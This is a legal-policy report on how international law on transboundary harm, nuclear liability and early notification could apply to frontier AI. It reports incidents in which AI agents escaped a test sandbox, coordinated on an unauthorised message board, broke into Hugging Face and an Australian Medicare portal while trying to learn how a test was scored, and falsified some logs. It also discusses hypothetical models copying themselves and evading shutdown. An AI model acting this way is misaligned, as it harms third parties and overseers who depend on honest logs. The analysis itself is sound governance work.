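- **The United States** said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice, or enough evidence that states felt legally bound, to support a general obligation.
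- **Britain** noted in 2021 that states had called this a non-binding norm, and concluded that there was not yet enough practice for a specific customary rule in cyberspace.
- **Israel** said in 2020 that it saw voluntary cooperation but no widespread practice that could support a binding rule.
- **New Zealand** said the same year that it was not yet convinced that a specific obligation for cyberspace had emerged.

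The American position matters most for frontier AI because many of the leading developers are American companies. An exposed state could answer that the general duty from *Corfu Channel* applies without a special rule for computers. Some lawyers take this view, but the United States would probably dispute it.

Even lawyers who accept a duty in cyberspace may interpret it narrowly. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations*, published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the American military academy West Point, quotes a 2021 law review article. According to that article, a state has no duty to prevent harmful operations or even monitor for them, and the duty applies only if the state knows about the operation and the harm is serious. The Lieber Institute also sees the climate opinion as support for due diligence as a general principle. However, the passages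 it cites concern environmental harm, so a sceptical government could accept them and still deny that they apply to computer networks.

The International Law Commission may clarify the law. In 2025 it took up "due diligence in international law" as a subject and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. In her first report, in April 2026, Ridings acknowledged a lack of clarity.

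### An AI-assisted pathogen release

Suppose a criminal uses a foreign company's model to help make a virus, and its release causes an epidemic. The harm is physical, but the virus causes it directly and the model only supplies information. The source state could compare the model to the stockpile of weapons and argue that the harm came from a later human choice. The exposed state could reply that the stockpile case concerns one state's decision to fight another, whereas governments routinely regulate dangerous products because criminals may misuse them.

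A government could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen this kind of misuse. Sayapin points out that scientists can already reconstruct viruses from published genetic sequences, which makes the work possible outside state laboratories. But the source state could use the same fact in its defence, arguing that the criminal would have succeeded without the model.

The criminal's role matters more for compensation than for breach. If the source state had no rules on testing models for this danger, it may have breached its duty no matter who released the virus. To recover its losses, the exposed state would also have to show what the International Court of Justice calls "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. The Court has held that a state can be liable even if the damage had other causes, but the exposed state would still need evidence that the lack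 of safeguards made a difference.

Due diligence would probably require the source state to make developers test whether powerful models can help someone make biological weapons, and to let a regulator delay a release. The Court expects states to use readily available technology to reduce a risk, so developers might also have to block dangerous requests. The country where the criminal made the virus would have its own obligations, because the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent the making of such weapons on its territory.

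### An AI agent in a foreign hospital's network

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. If one broke into a foreign hospital's network and copied patient records, the harm would not be physical, so the draft articles would not apply. If it disabled the systems that doctors rely on and patients died, the harm would be physical, even though it began with software. The exposed state would have a much better case under the customary duty, but it would still face the disagreement over due diligence in cyberspace.

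Past cyberattacks make it foreseeable that others could have physical effects and cause harm in other countries. Sayapin notes that the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted American fuel supplies. The NotPetya malware of 2017 first targeted Ukraine but spread around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. It would be harder for a source state to foresee that a particular AI agent would attack a hospital while doing an unrelated job, unless tests had shown similar behaviour.

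The legal position also depends on who sent the agent. If a government's cyber unit used it, the intrusion would be an act of the state, and the exposed state would not need to rely on due diligence. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, notes that states increasingly use AI to support cyber operations. If a criminal sent the agent, the source state would answer only for its own failure to prevent or stop the attack. If the agent exceeded a lawful user's instructions, there would be no criminal to blame, but the exposed state would have to find out what went wrong. This may be hard because machine-learning systems often use complex models whose internal processes are difficult to follow.

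A narrow view of due diligence would require the source state to act once it learned of the attack, for example by ordering the company to cut off the agent. A broader view would also have required the state to make developers test agents for hacking ability, restrict the agents' access and record their actions. Even the narrower duty would be hard to enforce against the United States and Britain because of the positions they took in 2021.

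### Loss of control of a model

A developer could lose control of a model that copied itself to outside computers or evaded attempts to shut it down. Whether this caused physical harm would depend on what the model did next. If it interfered with a power grid or a chemical plant, people abroad could die.

This case fits the stockpile comparison better than the pathogen case does. The model would cause harm without anyone choosing to misuse it, much as stored explosives can blow up by accident, although a careless user or a third party's insecure computers might contribute. A strict reader could still object that software lacks the physical properties of explosives.

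Under the draft articles, a source state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but it must keep trying to identify dangerous activities. The International Law Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. New research can also reveal a hidden weakness in an existing structure. Similarly, a model that seemed safe on release might become a recognised risk if researchers later discovered that it could evade its safeguards. Experts have publicly warned about loss of control, so a government could not call the general danger unforeseeable even if it could not predict how a particular model would fail.

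Because a government's care must match the possible harm, it might need to require official approval for the most dangerous training runs, require independent safety tests and make sure developers could shut a model down. It would also need to regulate developers' use of models inside their own companies, because if regulation began only at public release, a developer could lose control of a model before any official had examined it. But a government that took these steps would not automatically breach its duty if they failed.

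### Which state is the source?

The Czech Republic was clearly the source state for Temelín, even though the plant used American equipment. The source state is harder to identify for a frontier model, which may come from a company in one country, run in a data centre in a second and be used by someone in a third.

Under the International Law Commission's draft articles, if several states have authority over an activity, the one where it takes place has priority, so the duty would fall first on the country with the data centre. But that country may know little about the model, while the developer's home government could demand the company's test results or forbid a release. The Commission recognises one exception to the priority of territory: when a foreign ship passes through a country's coastal waters, the state whose flag it flies must prevent the harm. An exposed state could argue by analogy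 that the developer's government is responsible because it has the most control over the company.

The exposed state may not have to choose. The Commission says that states with overlapping jurisdiction must each comply and, where appropriate, act together. The International Court of Justice held in the climate opinion that an injured state may separately pursue each state whose wrongful act contributed to the damage. Each government's duty would then depend on what it could do:

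- the developer's home state could regulate training, testing and release;
- the state with the data centre could require security and stop the computers;
- the user's state could investigate and prosecute misuse.

Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, are harder to bring under the duty. If a criminal in the exposed state downloads such a model and uses it there, neither the user nor the computer is abroad. The exposed state would have to treat the model's development or release as the hazardous activity. It could not expect the developer's government to recall every copy, so the duty would have to apply mainly before release.

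### Could AI liability follow the nuclear model?

If an AI accident harms people abroad even though the source state took due care, the victims will need a liability rule. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* address this subject.

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the main treaties on nuclear liability, make the operator of a plant liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault. They channel liability to the operator, so victims generally cannot sue the companies that supplied the reactor or its parts. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and its liability may be capped. Cases normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. A war releases the operator from liability, but a terrorist attack does not by itself.

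This gives victims an obvious defendant with money to pay, but it protects suppliers and may leave large losses uncovered. Austria and Ireland have joined neither treaty. Austria's 1999 nuclear liability law does not cap damages or shield suppliers.

An AI treaty would first have to decide who counts as the operator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. If a treaty channelled liability to the local company, the American developer would have the same protection as a reactor supplier. Channelling liability to the developer would give victims a richer defendant, but the developer might have to pay for harm caused by another company's changes to the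 model.

An AI catastrophe would also be difficult to insure against. Insurers have begun to cover losses from chatbot errors, but they cannot easily estimate the probability or cost of a catastrophe. For nuclear accidents, governments sometimes cover losses beyond what private insurers will pay. Tran questions whether taxpayers should do the same for AI companies when the public benefit is less clear than with vaccines or energy. Compensation funds that several companies or states pay into could spread the cost, and strict liability would spare victims from having to prove a foreign company's negligence.

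Tran offers these as principles that AI law might borrow and does not propose a specific treaty. She doubts that countries competing for a lead in AI will readily agree to binding liability rules. Even the European Union has struggled to agree on such rules among its own members, and its proposed AI Liability Directive never became law. An AI treaty would also not help an exposed state if the countries that mattered most stayed outside it, as happened with the nuclear liability treaties at the time of Chernobyl.

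## Can an exposed state prove an AI risk as it would a nuclear one?

If a court accepted that the duty to prevent cross-border harm covers frontier AI, the exposed state would still have to show that a particular model or training run was dangerous. Ireland twice failed to show this about the MOX plant, even though the plant had a fixed location and measurable discharges. A state worried about AI has good evidence of what models can do, but much less evidence of how likely they are to cause a disaster, or when.

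### How engineers estimate the risk from a reactor

A reactor's neighbours can rely on some physical facts. The plant stays in one place, and engineers know which radioactive substances it contains and how those substances affect the body. The operator measures its discharges, and a neighbour can check them by sampling its own air and water. Harm tends to decrease with distance, although rain can bring down heavy fallout far away, as it did around Gävle in 1986.

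For accidents that have not happened, engineers use a probabilistic risk assessment, as Ireland's experts did at Sellafield. They list the events that could start an accident, then the equipment and people that should stop each one. They estimate from records and tests how often each of these safeguards fails, and multiply the figures. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

- A plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year.
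- All its backup generators fail on 1 in 500 of those occasions.
- Staff then fail to restore cooling in time in 1 case in 10.

Multiplying 0.05 by 0.002 and 0.1 gives 0.00001, or one accident in 100,000 years. The probability of at least one accident over a 40-year working life is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^40, or about 0.04 per cent. If the containment failed in 1 accident in 10, the chance of a large release would be about 0.004 per cent. In a real assessment, analysts add up many such sequences, then model where the wind would carry the release and what dose people would receive.

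An operator's estimate of how often a reactor core will melt can be badly wrong. Engineers may overlook a sequence of failures that leads to a meltdown, or treat failures as independent when one event can cause them all. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators. An exposed state can also compare the operator's estimate with the historical record. Five cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Old designs explain part of the gap between this rate and an estimate of one per 100,000, but the operator would have to explain the rest.

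Nobody can make the same calculation for an AI catastrophe. Researchers have no agreed list of the ways one could happen, no failure rates for most of the safeguards, and no past catastrophes to check an estimate against. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a subject for research.

### What the evidence on frontier AI shows

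An exposed state would probably begin with what developers publish. A system card, which a company issues with a model, describes the model's tests and safeguards. Some companies also publish risk reports, in which they judge whether their models could cause serious harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

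That admission is useful because it comes from the companies that know the models best. But it does not give a court a probability, since a company may be unable to rule out even a very unlikely danger. The company also chooses most of the tests and decides what to publish. Ireland made the same complaint about the MOX plant's 1993 environmental statement, which the developer had written.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides an outside check by testing models with the developers' agreement. For instance, it measures how often a model completes a hacking task on a simulated network. That rate is one of the numbers an exposed state would multiply in a calculation like the one for reactors. The state would still need to estimate how often someone would attempt such an attack, or a model would start one unprompted, and how often real defences would fail.

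The test results may mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a test might miss a dangerous ability, a problem that inspectors of steam pipes do not have.

More than 100 independent experts helped write the report, and more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. These features make it the nearest equivalent to the climate reports that the International Court of Justice relied on in 2025. A source state would quote the report's finding that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control in a way that leaves people no clear path to regaining it. The exposed state could answer that the report covers only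 evidence published before December 2025, and that newer models have since shown more ability to act on their own.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to weigh the experiments. It examines 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three members of the team independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered that property fully, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory.

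They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", and also deception, for which they had the most evidence. On autonomous replication, the two studies they found had opposite results. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, but this result depended heavily on how they scored the studies. No study did well on whether its results would hold in real use.

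Uuk and colleagues use "weakly" to describe the quality of the evidence and expressly do not mean that the risk is unlikely, though a lawyer for the source state would emphasise the word. They also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025. However, three of the team's six members are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the team chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

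Expert forecasts offer probabilities, but these vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups debated for months, and their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight. A court could treat the forecasts as evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but not as measurements of the risk.

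### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company was testing their hacking skills in what it thought was an isolated environment. The main model involved was one OpenAI used internally and did not intend to release.

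The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet and set up a message board that their developers had not authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. They obtained some private data and passwords but gained nothing from them, because they had misunderstood the scoring.

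People were slow to recognise the role of OpenAI's agents in the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

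OpenAI had monitoring software that it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it had not applied the software to these tests. This is strong evidence of insufficient care. An exposed state could argue that a government exercising due diligence would have required OpenAI to use it. The state would not need to estimate the chance of catastrophe to make this argument.

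The incident is weaker evidence of a much larger danger, though nuclear engineers do learn about disasters from near misses. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while the reactor was at low power, and staff closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of failure at Three Mile Island led to about half the core melting. American regulators now calculate how close each serious event came to damaging a core. The invented reactor above has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident each year, but once the outside power supply and all the generators have failed, the chance is 1 in 10, because only the staff's last attempt to restore cooling remains.

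Nobody knows how many safeguards remained in the Hugging Face incident. The agents escaped isolation, cooperated and pursued a goal that no human had set. To cause mass deaths, they would also have needed to reach systems that lives depend on, do serious damage there and keep going after people tried to stop them. The incident provides little evidence about whether they could have done so. Some agents refused to take part, and others hindered one another. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use.

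The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks a full inquiry should cover, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Until someone answers that question, the incident is much better evidence for a claim about further break-ins, such as one at a foreign hospital, than for a claim about human extinction.

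### An imagined request to halt a training run

Suppose a state asks an international court to halt the training of a new frontier model in another country. Both states have accepted the court's authority, and arbitrators will take over the case in three months. If the court applies the test that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea used in 2001, it will ask what harm is likely in those three months. Wolfrum wrote that a future event need only be probable, and Mensah looked for a "reasonable possibility" of interim harm that money could not repair.

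To show harm, the exposed state would do best to describe a specific danger, such as an agent escaping during training and disabling hospital systems, because the resulting deaths would plainly be irreparable. The source state would reply that training a model harms nobody and that any danger depends on later decisions about its release. That reply has been weaker since July 2026. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was never meant for public release, and agents had already begun reaching the internet without permission during training runs in May and June.

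**How likely?** The source state has the advantage here. It could quote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and point out that the exposed state has no probability for this model. The exposed state might cite the forecasts, but the short interim period would weaken its case. If the experts' 3 per cent were spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the chance of extinction in any three months would be about 1 in 10,000. An even spread is unrealistic because the danger should rise as models improve, but nobody can say how much of the risk falls in these three months.

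The exposed state could answer that 1 in 10,000 is an enormous risk when the harm is the death of everyone, since it amounts to an expected 800,000 deaths in a population of 8 billion. The International Law Commission's definition of risk supports this reasoning because it combines probability with magnitude. But the 2001 order left open whether magnitude helps to show urgency, and the judges' estimate of expected deaths would depend on a guess about the probability.

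A halt to training is the hardest order to justify, because the exposed state cannot name a day on which the run becomes dangerous. It would have a better case against the release of an open-weight model planned for a known date within the court's three-month period. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer cannot recall the weights, so the release would be irreversible. Mensah also accepted that a court may act against foreseeable harm whose full effects come later.

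Releasing a model for anyone to copy is harder to reverse than starting up the MOX plant. Mensah thought the arbitrators could still order Britain to decommission the plant if Ireland won. A court could similarly order a company to delete a model that exists only on its own computers, but not one that thousands of strangers have copied. The exposed state would still need evidence that the particular model could cause serious harm.

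The source state's best remaining argument is that an order might make its company lose months to a rival in a third country that the court cannot restrain, and might leave the world no safer. The exposed state could reply that OpenAI itself paused some training after the break-in and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. A pause is therefore possible, although OpenAI said it involved significant cost and delay. Wolfrum's objection would also remain, because a court that halted training whenever a state made a plausible claim would be granting halts almost automatically.

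Under the MOX test, a request for a general halt would probably fail. A narrower request might succeed if it addressed a specific failure that had already occurred, for instance by asking that the company run no further hacking tests without monitoring. The court could also order the two governments to exchange information, as ITLOS did. Such an order would suit the present evidence well, because Uuk and colleagues think that weak evidence of a potentially catastrophic danger justifies looking for better evidence.

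### A lawsuit takes longer than a model

International judges can act quickly on a request for an interim order. ITLOS gave its decision 24 days after Ireland's request. The rest of the case lasted until June 2008, more than six and a half years after Ireland started proceedings, and ended without a ruling on the MOX plant's safety. The dispute still mattered after this delay because the plant was still there.

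A frontier model may be out of date within months. OpenAI began training its new research models in May and June 2026, and by early July one of them was running the tests that led to the break-in. In late August the company was tightening its safeguards for a more capable model. A judgment about the first model several years later would have little practical value. The International Law Commission allows an exposed state six months to reply, which is longer than the whole episode lasted.

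Investigations also take time. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report less than six weeks after the company discovered its part in the attack. That was quick, and METR acknowledges a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Ireland's experts could spread their visits to Sellafield over two years because the buildings and tanks they were studying would still be there.

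An exposed state might therefore do better to challenge the source state's regulation than a particular model. It could argue that the source state has no adequate rules for testing, monitoring or isolating powerful models. A ruling on those rules would remain relevant to later models, so the exposed state would not have to start again with each release. The exposed state would still need evidence that the lack of adequate rules created a real risk, and an old incident would become less persuasive as developers changed their methods.

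### What a building reveals and a model does not

Ireland knew about the MOX plant years before it opened. A nuclear plant needs land, permits and a large workforce, and satellites can photograph its construction. If it leaks, outsiders can use the radioactive material to narrow down the source, as Sweden did after Chernobyl.

A large data centre, like a nuclear plant, is a visible building, and it uses a lot of electricity. But a photograph does not show whether its computers are training a frontier model or serving customers of an older one. To find out, the exposed state would need access to the company's records or cooperation from people inside.

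An exposed state might not even know that a model exists. Companies use new models internally before release and may never release some of them. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, other governments might have learned nothing about the model behind them. Hugging Face noticed a break-in on its own servers, much as Sweden noticed radiation on its own soil, but only after the damage was done.

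An order to stop is much harder to check for AI than for a nuclear plant because models can be copied. Inspectors can seal a fuel factory and return later to see whether the seal is intact. Model weights are computer files, which an employee or thief can copy to another country. OpenAI says it quarantined the weights of the main model after the break-in. An inspector could confirm that this copy was isolated, but could not easily prove that no other copy existed.

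The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 logs of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the logs they evaluated, though only on a small scale. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. Nuclear records can also be false, as BNFL's fuel measurements were in 1999, but those were falsified by staff, whom investigators could question.

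Access depended on OpenAI's consent too. The company set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators accepted no payment and said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. An exposed state would have had no right to send its own investigators.

### Where the AI claim is stronger

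Distance would help the source state of an AI risk less than it helped Britain in the MOX plant dispute. An AI agent can attack a computer on another continent as easily as one next door, and a virus engineered with AI could spread worldwide. Many states could therefore make the same complaint, and the source state would find it harder to dismiss them all as hostile, politically motivated neighbours.

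Exposed states also benefit from AI, which weakens their position a little. Ireland could say that it would get nothing from the MOX plant. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and many of them live in countries that build no frontier models. A court balancing the two sides' interests would take that benefit into account.

The most valuable evidence for an exposed state may come from the developers. BNFL did not warn the public that its plant might cause a catastrophe, but OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control". If the source state told a court that the danger was imaginary, it would have to explain why its own leading company disagreed.

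If the source state accepted its AI developers' warnings, the two states would at least partly agree about the danger, and a court might be more willing to apply precaution. The case could then be closer to the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases, where the governments agreed that the stock was depleted, than to the MOX dispute, where they agreed on no comparable danger.

The source state could reasonably reply that a company's statement does not bind its government, and that developers may have commercial reasons to stress how powerful their models are. OpenAI's warning was also conditional, since it concerned capable agents "without proper safeguards", and the company said it was strengthening its own. The dispute would then depend on whether those safeguards worked, which the exposed state could not judge without access to the company's systems.

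## Would an early notification duty work for AI incidents?

Australia learned from an OpenAI email that an AI agent run by the company had broken into an Australian government website. The email arrived on 10 September 2026, 12 weeks after the break-in on 18 June. Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention after Chernobyl to prevent this kind of delay, so the Australian case is a useful test of whether the same approach could work for AI.

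### Twelve weeks without a warning

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file.

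The documents show how slowly the news travelled (times are Australian):

- **19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m.** The agent broke into the portal. It was still 18 June in the United States.
- **By 12 August.** OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in, which it had found while reviewing billions of past test and training runs.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.
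- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.** Agency staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September.** They confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.
- **19 September.** The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in.

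OpenAI told Australia it had spent the weeks between finding the break-in and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported him saying that OpenAI had learned it is better to warn people even when it has only partial information.

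The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent's visits to three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. The government commissioned a rapid review but has published only the recommendations, so outsiders cannot check the review's findings.

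### What earlier notice would have changed

In 1986 the Soviet leaders knew about the explosion at Chernobyl well before they announced it. In the Medicare case nobody, including OpenAI, knew about the incident for almost eight weeks. A duty to report known incidents would have applied only from about 12 August, when OpenAI found out, so it could have removed only the last four weeks of the delay. To find out sooner, OpenAI would have needed to watch its agents more closely while they worked.

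The Soviet government also owned its reactor, whereas the American government does not own OpenAI, and no federal law required the company to report the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there had been no notification before 10 September. The American government therefore either did not know or did not tell Australia. If it did not know, a treaty requiring governments only to pass on what they knew would have made no difference.

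A warning about fallout can arrive before the fallout does, but a warning in August could not have stopped the agent from reading files in June. It could still have helped, because others could exploit the flaw the agent had used. Services Australia took the portal offline about five and a half days after the email arrived. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had moved at the same speed, it would have closed the flaw four weeks sooner.

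### Reporting laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union and two American states have passed laws that make developers of the most powerful models report incidents:

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
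| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate public authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

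None of these laws requires anyone to tell an affected foreign state about an incident. The EU's law comes closest, because the AI Office acts for 27 countries and national authorities may also receive the report. Governments outside the EU have no right to receive it. California may pass reports to the federal government, which could then warn another country but does not have to.

The Medicare break-in would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California, since it injured nobody and was nowhere near a catastrophe. The European code is stricter and requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI has signed the code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If the break-in was serious enough, a report was due by about 17 August, though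 to Brussels rather than Canberra. OpenAI could also have argued that the EU's AI Act covers only models placed on the EU market and that this agent was internal.

SB 53 goes further than the 1986 convention in one respect. Large developers must regularly send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if nothing has gone wrong. The state does not have to share these summaries with other governments, and the public cannot obtain them under its open records law.

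### Australia plans a law of its own

The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said that AI companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review created no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) correctly noted.

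Ministers have gone further than the recommendation. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), they plan a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", and they intend to introduce a bill in parliament in 2027. They have not yet said how many hours or days a company would have to give notice.

Such a law would let an exposed state get its warning directly from the developer, without a treaty or the source state's help. Sweden could not have used such a law before Chernobyl, because the reactor's operator did no business there. But the law would help only Australia, and it would be hard to enforce against a developer with no Australian customers or staff.

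### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. On 25 September 2026, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government announced the same channel the next day as one for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both statements, but the quoted passages do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the governments also set up a dialogue on AI, due to meet by November.

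In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still setting up the channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again that month, in China. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement recorded this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

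Even a working channel would have little to carry unless the governments knew about incidents. The Slovenian newspaper article Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers would tame artificial intelligence") argues that neither government currently gets the information it would need:

- In the United States, bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress. A voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling a regulator by any deadline.
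- In China the state has much more power over companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs.

The channel is bilateral, so Australia would gain nothing directly from it. The United States could warn China about an agent that had broken into Chinese systems and say nothing to other countries whose systems the same agent had entered.

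Plans for a wider agreement are at an earlier stage, and neither of the two examples here is a draft treaty. In September 2024, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice, scientists from China and the West called for agreements under which national authorities would register models, report incidents and prepare for emergencies. Australia is taking part in work on common global standards for reporting safety incidents, according to the *Terms of Reference* with which the prime minister's department (PM&C) set up the rapid review.

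### The 1986 clauses rewritten for AI

A treaty could keep the structure of the 1986 convention and change what each clause covers:

| Clause | Nuclear version | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely release of radioactive material from a listed facility or activity | A model acts on outside systems without permission, someone steals its weights, or its developer loses control of it |
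| Threshold | The release could matter for radiation safety in another state | Any break-in to a foreign government's systems or critical infrastructure; otherwise, likely serious harm abroad |
| Content | Time, place, cause, size and likely spread of the release, and protective measures | Systems affected, method used, what the model took or changed, whether it is still active, and how to block it |
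| Sender | The state where the accident happened | The developer at once, then the developer's home state |
| Recipient | Affected states and the IAEA | A contact point in each affected state that staff watch around the clock, and an international body |

The trigger clause would work for the Medicare break-in, which was a distinct event with an identifiable victim. It would work less well if nothing has left the developer's computers. Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model can help a novice make a virus. Other countries would want to know, but there has been no accident and no release. The treaty would need a separate duty to report dangerous abilities, and the source state might resist it because such a report could reveal commercial or military secrets. The 1986 convention covers only accidents, but an exposed state would also want to know about criminals misusing a model.

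Companies may also disagree with outsiders about which events are incidents. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used a German wiki only after outside researchers had written about it. The company saw the wiki activity as a research finding, unlike the Hugging Face break-in, which had security consequences for another company. That distinction has some basis, but an exposed state would not want the developer alone to draw it.

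A threshold for notification would be harder to define for AI incidents than for nuclear accidents. Sweden could suggest numerical trigger levels during the 1986 negotiations because radiation can be measured in becquerels, but AI incidents have no comparable unit. Services Australia rated the Medicare break-in "low impact", while ministers called it "unacceptable". If the duty had covered only significant incidents, OpenAI or the American government could reasonably have decided that Australia did not need to know.

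A rule based on the kind of target avoids this argument, because a break-in to a government system would count however little the agent took. It would also produce more reports. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents by October, and a government that received a formal warning about every one might start to ignore the warnings. The treaty could leave minor break-ins at private companies to ordinary contact between the developer and the victim.

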